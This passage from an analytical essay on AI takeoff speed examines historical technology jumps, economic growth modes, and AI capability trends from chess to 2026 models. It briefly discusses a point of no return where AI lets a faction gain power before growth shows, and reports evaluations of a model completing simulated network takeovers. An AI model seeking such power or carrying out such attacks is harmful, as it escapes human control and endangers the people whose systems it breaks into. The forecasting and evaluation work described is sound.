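The practical consequence is the same if tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. On a curve of the kind METR fits, with the lower gap of a factor of four, the length of task that AI can do has to double more than six times for success to rise from 10 to 90 percent, which takes over three and a half years at seven months per doubling. Differences between tasks thus make the rise in success more gradual.

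### Sudden for whom?

All these forecasts assume that somebody is watching the right trend and can act on it. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and technology, thinks this makes the usual studies of jumps almost useless for judging risk, because a few specialists may watch a number rise smoothly for years without knowing how important it will become. He prefers to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups, given how quickly those groups could notice, decide and respond. For example, European shipbuilders may have seen large ships improve continuously, but the effects would have been sudden for the Aztecs.

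Sempere, whose survey of 50 technologies prompted this objection, answered that he hadn't looked for ways to make inventions seem gradual. For example, he classed radar as a big jump even though engineers improved it in several steps during the Second World War. Those steps came so quickly that German submarines became much less effective. He added that if he had wrongly classed other jumps as gradual, his figure of 24 percent would be too low.

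This is a good defence of Sempere's survey, but it doesn't fully address Gwern's point about who has time to react. A change is sudden for a group if it happens faster than the group can respond, and no study of the technology alone can measure that. But almost any important invention will surprise somebody, so Gwern's test would make sudden change seem very common. The test is more useful for deciding who needs a warning than for estimating how often technologies jump. The intercontinental missile was a much larger jump than radar's wartime improvements by any ordinary measure, but both superpowers had expected it and were ready to build their own.

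### Would the economy give a warning?

Christiano measures takeoff speed by world output, so it matters whether output would change before people lost the ability to respond. Kokotajlo argues that it might not. He is mainly concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would lead to both this point and faster economic growth, but the two might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time.

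A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace most workers, but could still be worth using to advise a political faction. Speeding up the whole economy may require new factories and robots, while gaining political power may require only persuading the right people. A government might also keep its best systems secret. In such cases, people could lose control before the growth begins, and takeoff could still be slow by Christiano's test, which requires output to double over four years before it doubles in one.

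Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. He argues that by 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and that others could do little to reverse this. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and its growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850.

Christiano disputed the example. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. World population growth rose too, from 0.09 to 0.18 percent a year. The figures are rough, and population isn't output, but they suggest that an observer in the leading countries could have noticed the change before 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the case supported him less than he had thought, and agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better indicator than world output.

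Christiano's stronger reply is that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did. Companies could therefore use them to speed up the economy months or years before anybody built a much better system. Steam and electricity took decades to have large effects on output, but they needed new engines and factories, while much AI software can run on existing computers.

The disagreement depends largely on how long it takes to put AI to use compared with how fast it improves. Suppose the length of task that AI can do doubles every seven months. If a new system takes two years to affect output, then by the time its effects appear, the newest systems can do tasks about eleven times as long. If the delay is six months, the factor is less than two. Christiano's reply is convincing for software that businesses can adopt at once, but much weaker for robots, factories and heavily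 regulated work, which make up a large part of the economy.

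## Can a few rare steps account for most of long-run change?

A few rare steps can account for most of a total if step sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large values make up much of the sum. The few strongest earthquakes, for example, release most of the energy from all earthquakes, and profits from inventions look similar. But the best case for rare steps in long-run change comes from the handful of times when the growth of the whole economy sped up.

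### How much the largest events hold

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is bigger than x is:

P(size > x) = (m / x)^a

Here m is the smallest possible size, and the exponent a sets how heavy the tail is. If a is 3, doubling the size threshold makes events above it eight times rarer. If a is 1, it makes them only twice as rare, so the biggest events matter much more.

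As long as a is above 1, the top fraction q of events holds this share of the total:

share = q^(1 − 1/a)

The smallest event in the top fraction q has size m × q^(−1/a). In a Pareto distribution, the average of all events above any size is a / (a − 1) times that size. The top group's average is therefore q^(−1/a) times the overall average, and multiplying by q gives the group's share of the total.

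| Exponent a | Top 10% of events hold | Top 1% hold | Top 0.1% hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 53% |

At an exponent of 1 or less, the formula does not apply because the average is infinite. In practice, the average of the events seen so far tends to keep rising as more events occur.

When the tail is heavy, a short record usually understates the average. Suppose a is 1.1 and the record contains 100 events. The top 0.1 percent of events account for 53 percent of the long-run total, but there is a 90 percent chance that none of the 100 belongs to that group. If none does, the average of the record will typically be less than half the true average, and nobody could tell from the data. The one record in ten that does include such an event will probably overstate the average.

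### What inventions are worth

AI Impacts' large robust jumps made up 1.4 percent of data points and 14 percent of progress, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.9. The comparison is rough because both percentages are averages over very different trends.

Earnings from inventions are more unequal. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10 percent of inventions earned between 48 and 93 percent of all returns in eight datasets on company and university inventions. Pareto distributions with these shares would have exponents between about 1.5 and 1.03. Older estimates of the value of European patents give shares at the lower end of the 48 to 93 percent range. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reports that the top 10 percent of patents held 69 percent of the value in France, 56 percent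 in Britain and 47 percent in Germany, while the bottom half held between 2 and 7 percent.

Scherer and Harhoff conclude that a research programme with many failures may still be worthwhile, because a few successes can pay for everything. They also warn that funding many projects won't remove the risk. With ordinary distributions, halving the typical error in the average return takes four times as many projects. With a Pareto exponent of 1.5, it takes eight times as many, and with 1.1 about two thousand times as many.

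Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, found an even heavier tail, with exponents of about 0.6 to 1 for the returns on patents. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite average, so the tail must end somewhere, since no invention is worth more than the whole world economy. Economists also disagree about whether the far tail is Pareto or the somewhat thinner lognormal, but under either distribution a few inventions earn most of the money.

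*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) links important inventions to later productivity growth. The researchers compared the texts of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010, and scored a patent highly if its wording resembled later patents much more than earlier ones. They called the top 10 percent breakthroughs and built an index of how many appeared each year, relative to the population. Breakthroughs came in three waves, in the 1870s, from 1920 to 1935, and since 1985. When the index was one standard deviation higher, productivity grew 0.5 to 2 percent a year faster over the next ten years.

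This is good evidence that important inventions cluster and that growth tends to follow, although something else could have caused both. It isn't evidence that a handful of inventions accounted for most of the growth, because the top 10 percent includes hundreds of thousands of patents. The score also misses some famous inventions, ranking pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

### Many small inventions and a few huge ones

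The economist Robin Hanson, who has long argued against sudden AI takeoff, uses "lumpiness" to mean the degree to which progress comes in a few big steps rather than many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that most innovation is many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. As an example, he remembered that the performance of the best locomotive at any given time since about 1800 followed a fairly smooth curve, and that the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the progress.

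Overall progress can look smooth even if returns are very unequal, because there are so many inventions. Suppose there are a million of them and the exponent is 1.5. The top 1 percent, or ten thousand inventions, would then hold 22 percent of the value, but the single best one would hold only about 1 percent.

The conflict is real if the exponent is close to 1. At 1.1, the best of the million inventions would hold about 28 percent of the value, and progress wouldn't look smooth at all. The data on returns are consistent with exponents this low, but profits aren't the same as progress. Kelly and colleagues point out that a patent on a minor advance can make a lot of money by restricting competition. The last small improvement that makes a product usable can also earn profits that are partly due to many earlier ones. Hanson adds that big ideas usually need many small complementary ideas before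 they work, as Mokyr's macroinventions did, and this spreads out their effects.

So Hanson's claim is fairly well supported for broad measures such as product costs, which Farmer and Lafond found to change smoothly. It has much less support if it means that the biggest inventions account for little of the value.

Lumpiness matters for AI partly because it affects how much warning people would get. Hanson gives the example of a technology that arrives in one lump, after an average wait of 200 years. Its chance of arriving next year is 0.5 percent, which may be high enough to worry about now. If it instead takes a hundred equal steps in sequence, each with an average wait of two years, the total wait will typically be within about 10 percent of 200 years, and it's safe to assume the technology won't arrive next year. Anybody who can count the steps also knows roughly how many are left. If a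 few steps are much bigger than the others, people get less warning than with equal steps but more than with a single lump.

### Can citations show whether AI research is lumpier?

Even if most technology isn't lumpy, AI could be an exception. Hanson proposed testing this with citations. Dividing each paper's citation count by the average for its field and year gives distributions that look nearly the same in most fields. Hanson reasoned that if machine learning progressed in unusually big steps, its citations should be unusually concentrated on a few papers. He expected that they wouldn't be, but he hadn't measured this.

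The main weakness of the test, which Hanson recognised, is that citations may depend on how papers rank and not on how much better one is than another. Suppose the best idea in one field is ten times as valuable as the second best, and in another field it is only slightly better. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper most and the second best a bit less, the two fields will have the same distribution of citations, and the test will miss the difference it was meant to find.

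Patents suggest that this is a serious problem. Silverberg and Verspagen found exponents of 3 to 5 for citations, compared with 0.6 to 1 for returns. With an exponent of 3, the top 1 percent of patents would get 5 percent of the citations, while the top 1 percent by value would hold far more of the money. Kelly and colleagues note that Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent had received ten citations by 2018, one fewer than a five-year-old's patent for a way of swinging on a swing. The comparison is unfair to Bell's patent because records before 1947 are poor, but it shows how loosely citations can track importance.

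We would therefore learn little about whether progress in machine learning is smooth from an ordinary result for the field. An extreme result would be more informative, though papers that introduce popular tools or datasets can be cited very often without improving performance much. One impressive system can't settle the question either, since even a fairly smooth field produces an occasional lump. Hanson thinks AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was such a lump, and no bigger than one would expect from computing's earlier record.

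### A few steps in the pace of growth

Hanson's second claim suggests nearly the opposite. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), he argues that innovation is smooth but that its pace has changed in about four enormous steps. Between these steps, the economy doubled at a roughly steady pace for long periods, called growth modes.

| Growth mode | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
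|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Largest animal brain | 30 million years | From nothing |
| Hunting, with human culture | Population | 250,000 years | About 120 times |
| Farming | Population | 1,000 years | About 240 times |
| Industry | Economic output | 15 years | About 60 times |

Each growth mode before the present one lasted roughly seven to twenty doublings, and each transition took well under one doubling time of the previous mode. For the Industrial Revolution, this means only that it took well under a thousand years. If the next transition follows the same pattern, it would take well under fifteen years, and Hanson expects a decade at most. A further speed-up of 60 to 240 times would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

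If Hanson is right, these few steps account for most of long-run change. By the estimates in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), world output in 2000 was about 600 times what farming and hunting alone would have produced. The steps produced this gap through compounding, without a jump in the level of output.

Most inventions that look revolutionary didn't change the growth rate. Hanson notes that language, writing and computers had no visible effect on it when they appeared, though they may have been necessary for later steps. The steps on his list also don't all measure the same thing. The 120-fold step compares the growth of brains with the growth of human population, and Hanson concedes in an earlier paper that the two aren't directly comparable. The first step started from zero, so it has no measurable size. Only the farming and industry steps are comparisons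 between one economy and another.

The 2000 paper fits these modes to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. Hanson's first model, a sum of four exponential curves, missed the data by an average of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbola missed by 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. The sum of exponentials has an advantage in this comparison because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. One of the four curves, with a doubling time of 58 years, doesn't match any obvious era. The model includes it because growth sped up more gradually between farming and industry than the other curves allow.

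Hanson preferred a second version, in which old and new modes can either replace or help each other:

output = (old^c + new^c)^(1/c)

The economy switches to the faster mode suddenly when c is large and very gradually when c is near zero. Hanson estimates c at 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. The difference makes some sense, because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry gave farmers better tools.

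This version has overestimated growth since Hanson wrote the paper. It has the industrial mode doubling every 6.3 years and drawing level with the older economy in 2020, which implies that world output should have been growing by about 5.5 percent a year by then and should have multiplied by about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019. Output only doubled over that period, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). The simpler version did better in an earlier test that used data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, while the preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

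### Would another step be a fast takeoff?

In Hanson's example of how the next transition might look, a new mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its previous value in 2040 and by 6 percent in 2041, so its effect grows at least fifteenfold in a year. If growth was previously 4.7 percent a year and the effect keeps multiplying by fifteen each year, growth is about 5 percent in 2041, 9 percent in 2042 and 68 percent in 2043. From early 2043, output doubles within twelve months, after rising by about a quarter in the previous four years. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though Hanson assumed that the new mode would arrive as gradually, relative to its own speed, as industry did.

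AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) extends Christiano's test to slower economies. The researchers looked for times when output doubled in n years without first having doubled within some period of 4n years, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, when it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. The second case coincides with the beginning of farming.

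The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list, because growth had already sped up enough before it. This agrees with Hanson's finding that farming arrived sharply and industry gradually, but the two studies aren't independent, because both rely mainly on De Long's figures. So only farming, the older and worse documented of the two big economic transitions people usually cite, resembles a fast takeoff.

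### One curve instead of several steps

David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described the same history with a single process:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero, while a B above zero means that a bigger economy grows faster. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, which anyone can use without depleting them, and better ideas let the world feed more people.

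Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Every doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46 percent, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. An endless series of doublings therefore takes a finite time. If this pattern began with the nineteen-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next doubling would take thirteen years and the one after that nine, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's median date is 2047, partly because his curve overstates how fast the economy is growing today.

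Output can't become infinite, and he doesn't expect it to. He suggests the result may point to much faster growth, most plausibly from AI, or to an economy less stable than the last two centuries imply.

Unlike earlier models, Roodman's includes chance. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, and so delay everything after it. Including chance lets him ask whether the farming and industrial revolutions were separate steps or ordinary variation around an accelerating trend. Most of the data points are close to what the model predicts from the earlier ones, falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions.

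But that fit is suspiciously good. If the model described random variation correctly, only about a fifth of the points should fall in that range. The historical figures are smoother than they should be, as they would be if scholars had filled the gaps with smooth guesses. The model also predicted the Industrial Revolution somewhat poorly. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 percent chance of output as extreme as that of 1820. He accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes.

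### How much of the ancient record is guesswork?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel found that most figures for the premodern economy are extremely unreliable. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the economist Michael Kremer's well-known population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeological data are somewhat better grounded, but they don't fit a steady acceleration well. Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that this could just as well have been a one-off change as part of a much older trend.

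A small error in one population estimate can erase the apparent acceleration in growth. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so population growth rises from 0.037 percent a year in the first period to 0.061 percent in the second. If the population in AD 1 was 1.5 times as large, growth instead slows from 0.042 to 0.034 percent. The real error could easily be larger.

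Christiano accepted this point in reply to Garfinkel, but thought it mostly removed one piece of evidence for steady acceleration without adding any for separate steps. A model with several growth modes can fit almost any data because it has more adjustable parameters. After 1500, where the data are better, the growth rate rose over centuries rather than switching from one constant rate to another. Garfinkel also mainly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output (B = 1), while Roodman's model requires only B above zero.

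Christiano's argument is persuasive for the transition to industry, and Hanson's unexplained 58-year mode supports it. The case for a separate step is stronger for farming, because growing food clearly differs from finding it, but the data for that transition are also the worst.

The two readings are closer than they sound. In Hanson's simple model, each mode grows at a constant rate from the beginning, without any jumps, and the world's growth rate rises when a faster mode becomes large enough to matter. Roodman points out that this implies the industrial economy already existed in some tiny form two million years ago. That is hard to take literally, but a small, fast-growing region or industry can raise world growth in the same way. A step in world growth is therefore weak evidence that any one invention caused it, as Hanson now suspects.

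### What three or four events can support

Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, argues that either reading makes another acceleration plausible this century. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues more modestly that it would be unwise to rule out another acceleration, because growth has sped up a great deal over history and nobody fully understands why. Both arguments are reasonable, and they are good replies to anyone who thinks growth must stay at 3 percent. They are much less useful for estimating when another step will come or how big it will be.

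Hanson's preferred fit gives about nine doublings of output under hunting, just under eight under farming and about nine under industry by 2000. Output doubled again by 2019, bringing the total to about 27. If a new growth mode is equally likely to begin during any doubling, two steps in 27 doublings suggest a chance of about 7 percent per doubling, or 33 percent over a century at the recent pace. But with only two events, a standard 95 percent range for the century runs from 5 to 76 percent. Including the evolution of brains adds one step and about sixteen doublings, which hardly changes the best guess.

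Even this range is too narrow, because it takes Hanson's modes for granted. He identified them after looking at the data, and the method assumes that a faster mode is still possible. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, or if growth is close to a physical limit, the chance could be much lower. If AI can do most human work soon, the chance could be much higher, but that conclusion would have to come from studying AI, because nothing in the growth figures identifies AI as the next step. Hanson is unsure what that step will be, and suggests it could be a new way to spread innovations, such as a new kind of language or the direct transfer of brain states.

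The size of the next step is just as uncertain. If it comes from the same distribution as the three measurable ones, it has an even chance of falling between the smallest and the largest of them. If we count only farming and industry, the chance is one in three. Hanson's preferred model gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he called remarkably precise. His simpler model, fitted to the same data, gives a range of 0.05 to 4 years.

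## Has AI progress jumped so far, and did the jumps matter?

AI has not made a clear jump of much more than ten years' worth of progress on any measure that researchers have checked. Progress in the game of Go came closest. This is only limited reassurance, because AI improves so quickly that ten years of progress would be enormous, and some much smaller steps have had large effects.

Only two of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, chess and image recognition, were about AI. Neither contained a jump of even ten years, though Grace points out that two trends aren't very many.

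### Chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and gives each an Elo rating, which predicts results. A program rated 200 points above its opponent should score about 76 percent. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best rating rises steadily from 1984 to 2018, with one noticeable step in 2008 equal to four years of progress. Elsewhere, AI Impacts dates this step to 2007 and puts it at just over five years.

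Part of the step came from the testing equipment, because the association moved some programs to a much faster computer just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. But the new program was also a real advance, since two other rating lists, which hadn't changed their hardware, rose sharply at about that time.

The famous event in computer chess came much earlier, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best machine rating passed the best human rating only in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the human record was Kasparov's 2851. The step came a year or two later, when machines were already ahead, and few people outside computer chess noticed it. The Swedish list covers programs on standard hardware, so it can't show whether Deep Blue, a purpose-built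 machine, was ahead of the trend.

### AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 researchers competed each year to write programs that could label them. The best entry mislabelled 28.2 percent of the images in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, mislabelled 16.4 percent.

If the error rate falls in a straight line, the earlier pace was 2.4 percentage points a year. AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points then equals 3.9 years of progress, which puts it 2.9 years ahead of the trend after subtracting the year that had passed. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives 3 years on this assumption, 4 if the error rate falls by a constant proportion, and 6 if its reciprocal rises in a straight line. The researchers find the last two assumptions more plausible, because cutting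 the error rate from 2 percent to 1 is harder than cutting it from 50 percent to 49. All three estimates depend on a trend with only two data points, so the true figure could be higher or lower than any of them.

AlexNet nonetheless redirected the field. Before it, most researchers doubted neural networks and the value of very large datasets. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Fei-Fei Li led the ImageNet project for years despite discouragement from colleagues. Within two years of AlexNet's win, nearly every team in the ImageNet contest used a similar network.

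AlexNet could have this effect because it was easy to copy. Its designers published their method, and it ran on two ordinary graphics cards. Labelling photographs slightly better wasn't worth much in itself, but researchers learned that they could expect further gains from bigger networks and more data. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano described AlexNet as a prototype that changed people's views very quickly, while the larger practical gains came later and were much less surprising.

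### AlphaGo

Go programs improved gradually for decades. Then in 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

Just before the second match, Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the advance was less sudden than it looked. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program that Brundage knew of. By his reading of DeepMind's data, a version with 48 processors and one graphics chip would have been only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. Adding hardware to the same program raised its Elo rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, roughly the gap between amateur and professional. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while some rival programs had one or two.

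In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was only one year too early. But Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading programs, thought a win was about ten years away.

Brundage's adjustments help explain why AlphaGo advanced so far, but the advance was just as large for its opponents whether it came from new ideas or a bigger budget. His argument is more useful for forecasting, because the old trend is a poor guide when a rich company starts spending heavily on a problem that a few enthusiasts had been working on.

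### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat an earlier AlphaGo 100 games to none (Goodhill, 2017).

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for fast takeoff. Hanson had argued that AI would need much accumulated human knowledge and many components from different companies. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go, and one laboratory had built it with a simpler design than its predecessors'. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to being far better than them in about two years, without any AI system improving its own design.

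Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice games, but answered that people had still needed centuries to learn it. That is true, but a program that can play millions of games of Go in a few days can't practice nearly that fast on tasks where each attempt is slow or expensive, such as drug trials. Hanson replied that one large gain shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often such gains occur.

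Four years later, Christiano tried to measure the gain. He estimated that Go programs had previously improved by about 200 Elo points a year, and that DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead of the trend. Faster hardware during play explained at least two of those 11 years, and ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate differences between the strongest programs. Christiano had begun the conversation by granting that DeepMind was about 5 years ahead, but ended with a best guess of 10.

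Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs could look back and find a metric that made AlphaGo seem predictable. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. His final estimate was ten years of progress, just enough to count as a moderate jump, which supports Yudkowsky's view that AlphaGo was a big advance. But DeepMind took about two years and several versions to make that advance, so the biggest single step was probably smaller than ten years.

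The two men also disagreed about which kind of progress AGI will resemble. Christiano thinks big jumps mostly happen in small fields that few people have invested in, as Go was, and become much rarer once a technology has grown into an industry with billions of dollars invested in it. Yudkowsky expects AGI to be more like an invention than an industry's steady improvement. AlphaGo doesn't settle the disagreement because it fits both accounts, as a surprising invention in a field where hardly anybody had spent much money.

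AlphaGo Zero's practical effects were also small for the size of the advance. Go players began to train with similar programs, but a superhuman Go player had no use elsewhere in the economy. Its successor, AlphaZero, could also learn chess and the Japanese game shogi, which some people have called a jump in the ability to play many games with one system. AI Impacts hadn't investigated this claim, but noted that such a jump would mean less if few people had previously tried to build a system like this.

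### Emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did little better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the suddenness came from how the tasks were scored. On one large set of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent cases occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When the researchers scored arithmetic by how close each answer was, performance improved smoothly with model size.

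This effect also makes small gains in reliability so important on long tasks, and the sudden gains are still real. A computer program that almost works is often useless, so an all-or-nothing score can be closer to what matters. The graded score gives better warning, since it can rise for years before the all-or-nothing score moves.

Researchers have had only partial success in predicting these gains. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to estimate when larger models would acquire it without extra training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Leading developers were increasing their computing power by about that factor each year, so the method might give a year's warning.

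Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reviewed existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes as models grow, and found predictable improvement in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to an experiment could change the whole pattern. Progress on a graded score can therefore be smooth even if nobody can predict when the useful ability will arrive.

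### A small step and a lasting acceleration

A single test may be unrepresentative, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many into its Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, AI capabilities made a small jump in late 2024 and have improved faster since.

The best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or about 3.4 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which scored 135.9. At the earlier rate, that gain of 5.9 points would have taken about 1.8 years. It took three months, so the score came about 1.5 years ahead of the earlier trend.

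Even that may be too high, because progress in those fifteen months was unusually slow. Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. This implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. At that pace, o1-preview's step equals only nine months of progress, or six after the same subtraction.

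The faster progress after the step has mattered much more than the step itself. By September 2026 the best score was 167, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the index had kept rising by 3.4 points a year after June 2024, it would have reached about 138. The step accounts for about 5 points of the 29-point difference, and the faster progress accounts for the rest. If the index had risen by 8 points a year instead, the difference would be 19 points, and the step would account for about 4 of them.

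The index has no natural unit, so a 15-point gain at one level may not mean the same as a 15-point gain at another. It is also an average, so it can hide a sharp improvement in one ability.

The index also shows how hard AI Impacts' standard is to meet in a fast-moving field. At 15 points a year, a jump worth ten years would be 150 points, more than three times the total gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra. A large jump, worth 100 years, would be 1,500 points.

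### A test that went from almost nothing to almost everything

Scores on a single benchmark can change far more abruptly than the index. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at the time scored 0.5 percent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July. On 3 September, the foundation reported scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model sees and remembers. The lower score, which the foundation considers the fair comparison with other models, came from its standard harness. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to help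 the model keep track of a long game.

The score rose 70 points in six weeks, from the July result to 99.9 percent. More than half of that gain comes from the change of harness. The better harness is a real improvement for anyone who uses the model, but it isn't evidence that the model itself improved by that much.

The low starting point also makes the number of doublings sensitive to small changes in the initial score. The foundation first reported the best initial score as 0.37 percent and later revised it to 0.50, which reduces the progress up to July from 6.4 doublings to 5.9. The next 32 points, from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness, were only about one more doubling. Nearly all the progress therefore happened by July when measured in doublings, but slightly more than half happened afterwards when measured in percentage points.

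AI Impacts excludes metrics that start from zero, and ARC-AGI-3 is very close to being one. It had no earlier trend, and designers of such tests deliberately look for tasks that current models can't do. A fast rise from a very low score is therefore to be expected when models begin to learn a new kind of task. Meanwhile, the general index rose by 17 points in the thirteen months to September 2026, about its usual pace.

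### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case of a small step with large effects is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so good at breaking into computer systems that it did not release the model to the public.

Mythos was not far off the existing trend on the general index, according to a graph Gary Marcus cited in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, also thought people were making too much of the model's ability to complete long programming tasks, because the usual measure requires success only half the time.

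Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), however, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a separate index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. By AI Impacts' standard, even thirteen months would be far too small to count as a jump.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But it was the first model to finish the whole attack, which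 it did in three of ten attempts.

Later results make luck a poor explanation for Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten. Taken alone, the first result could be partly luck. If Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 were equally good, there would be about an 11 percent chance that all three successes in their twenty attempts belonged to Mythos Preview.

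Marcus's objection to the 50 percent standard is also weaker for attacks than for ordinary work. A company can't use an accountant who is right 30 percent of the time, but an attacker who succeeds 30 percent of the time can try again. Ten independent attempts would give a 97 percent chance of at least one success.

A real victim might notice the first few attempts. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but that it was not yet known whether it could attack well-defended ones.

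AISI's forecasts had been too low. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that trend. AISI was unsure whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend.

### What defenders did with it

Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers could use them. The programme included over 40 organisations besides the launch partners, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits. At the launch, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported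 in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand such flaws.

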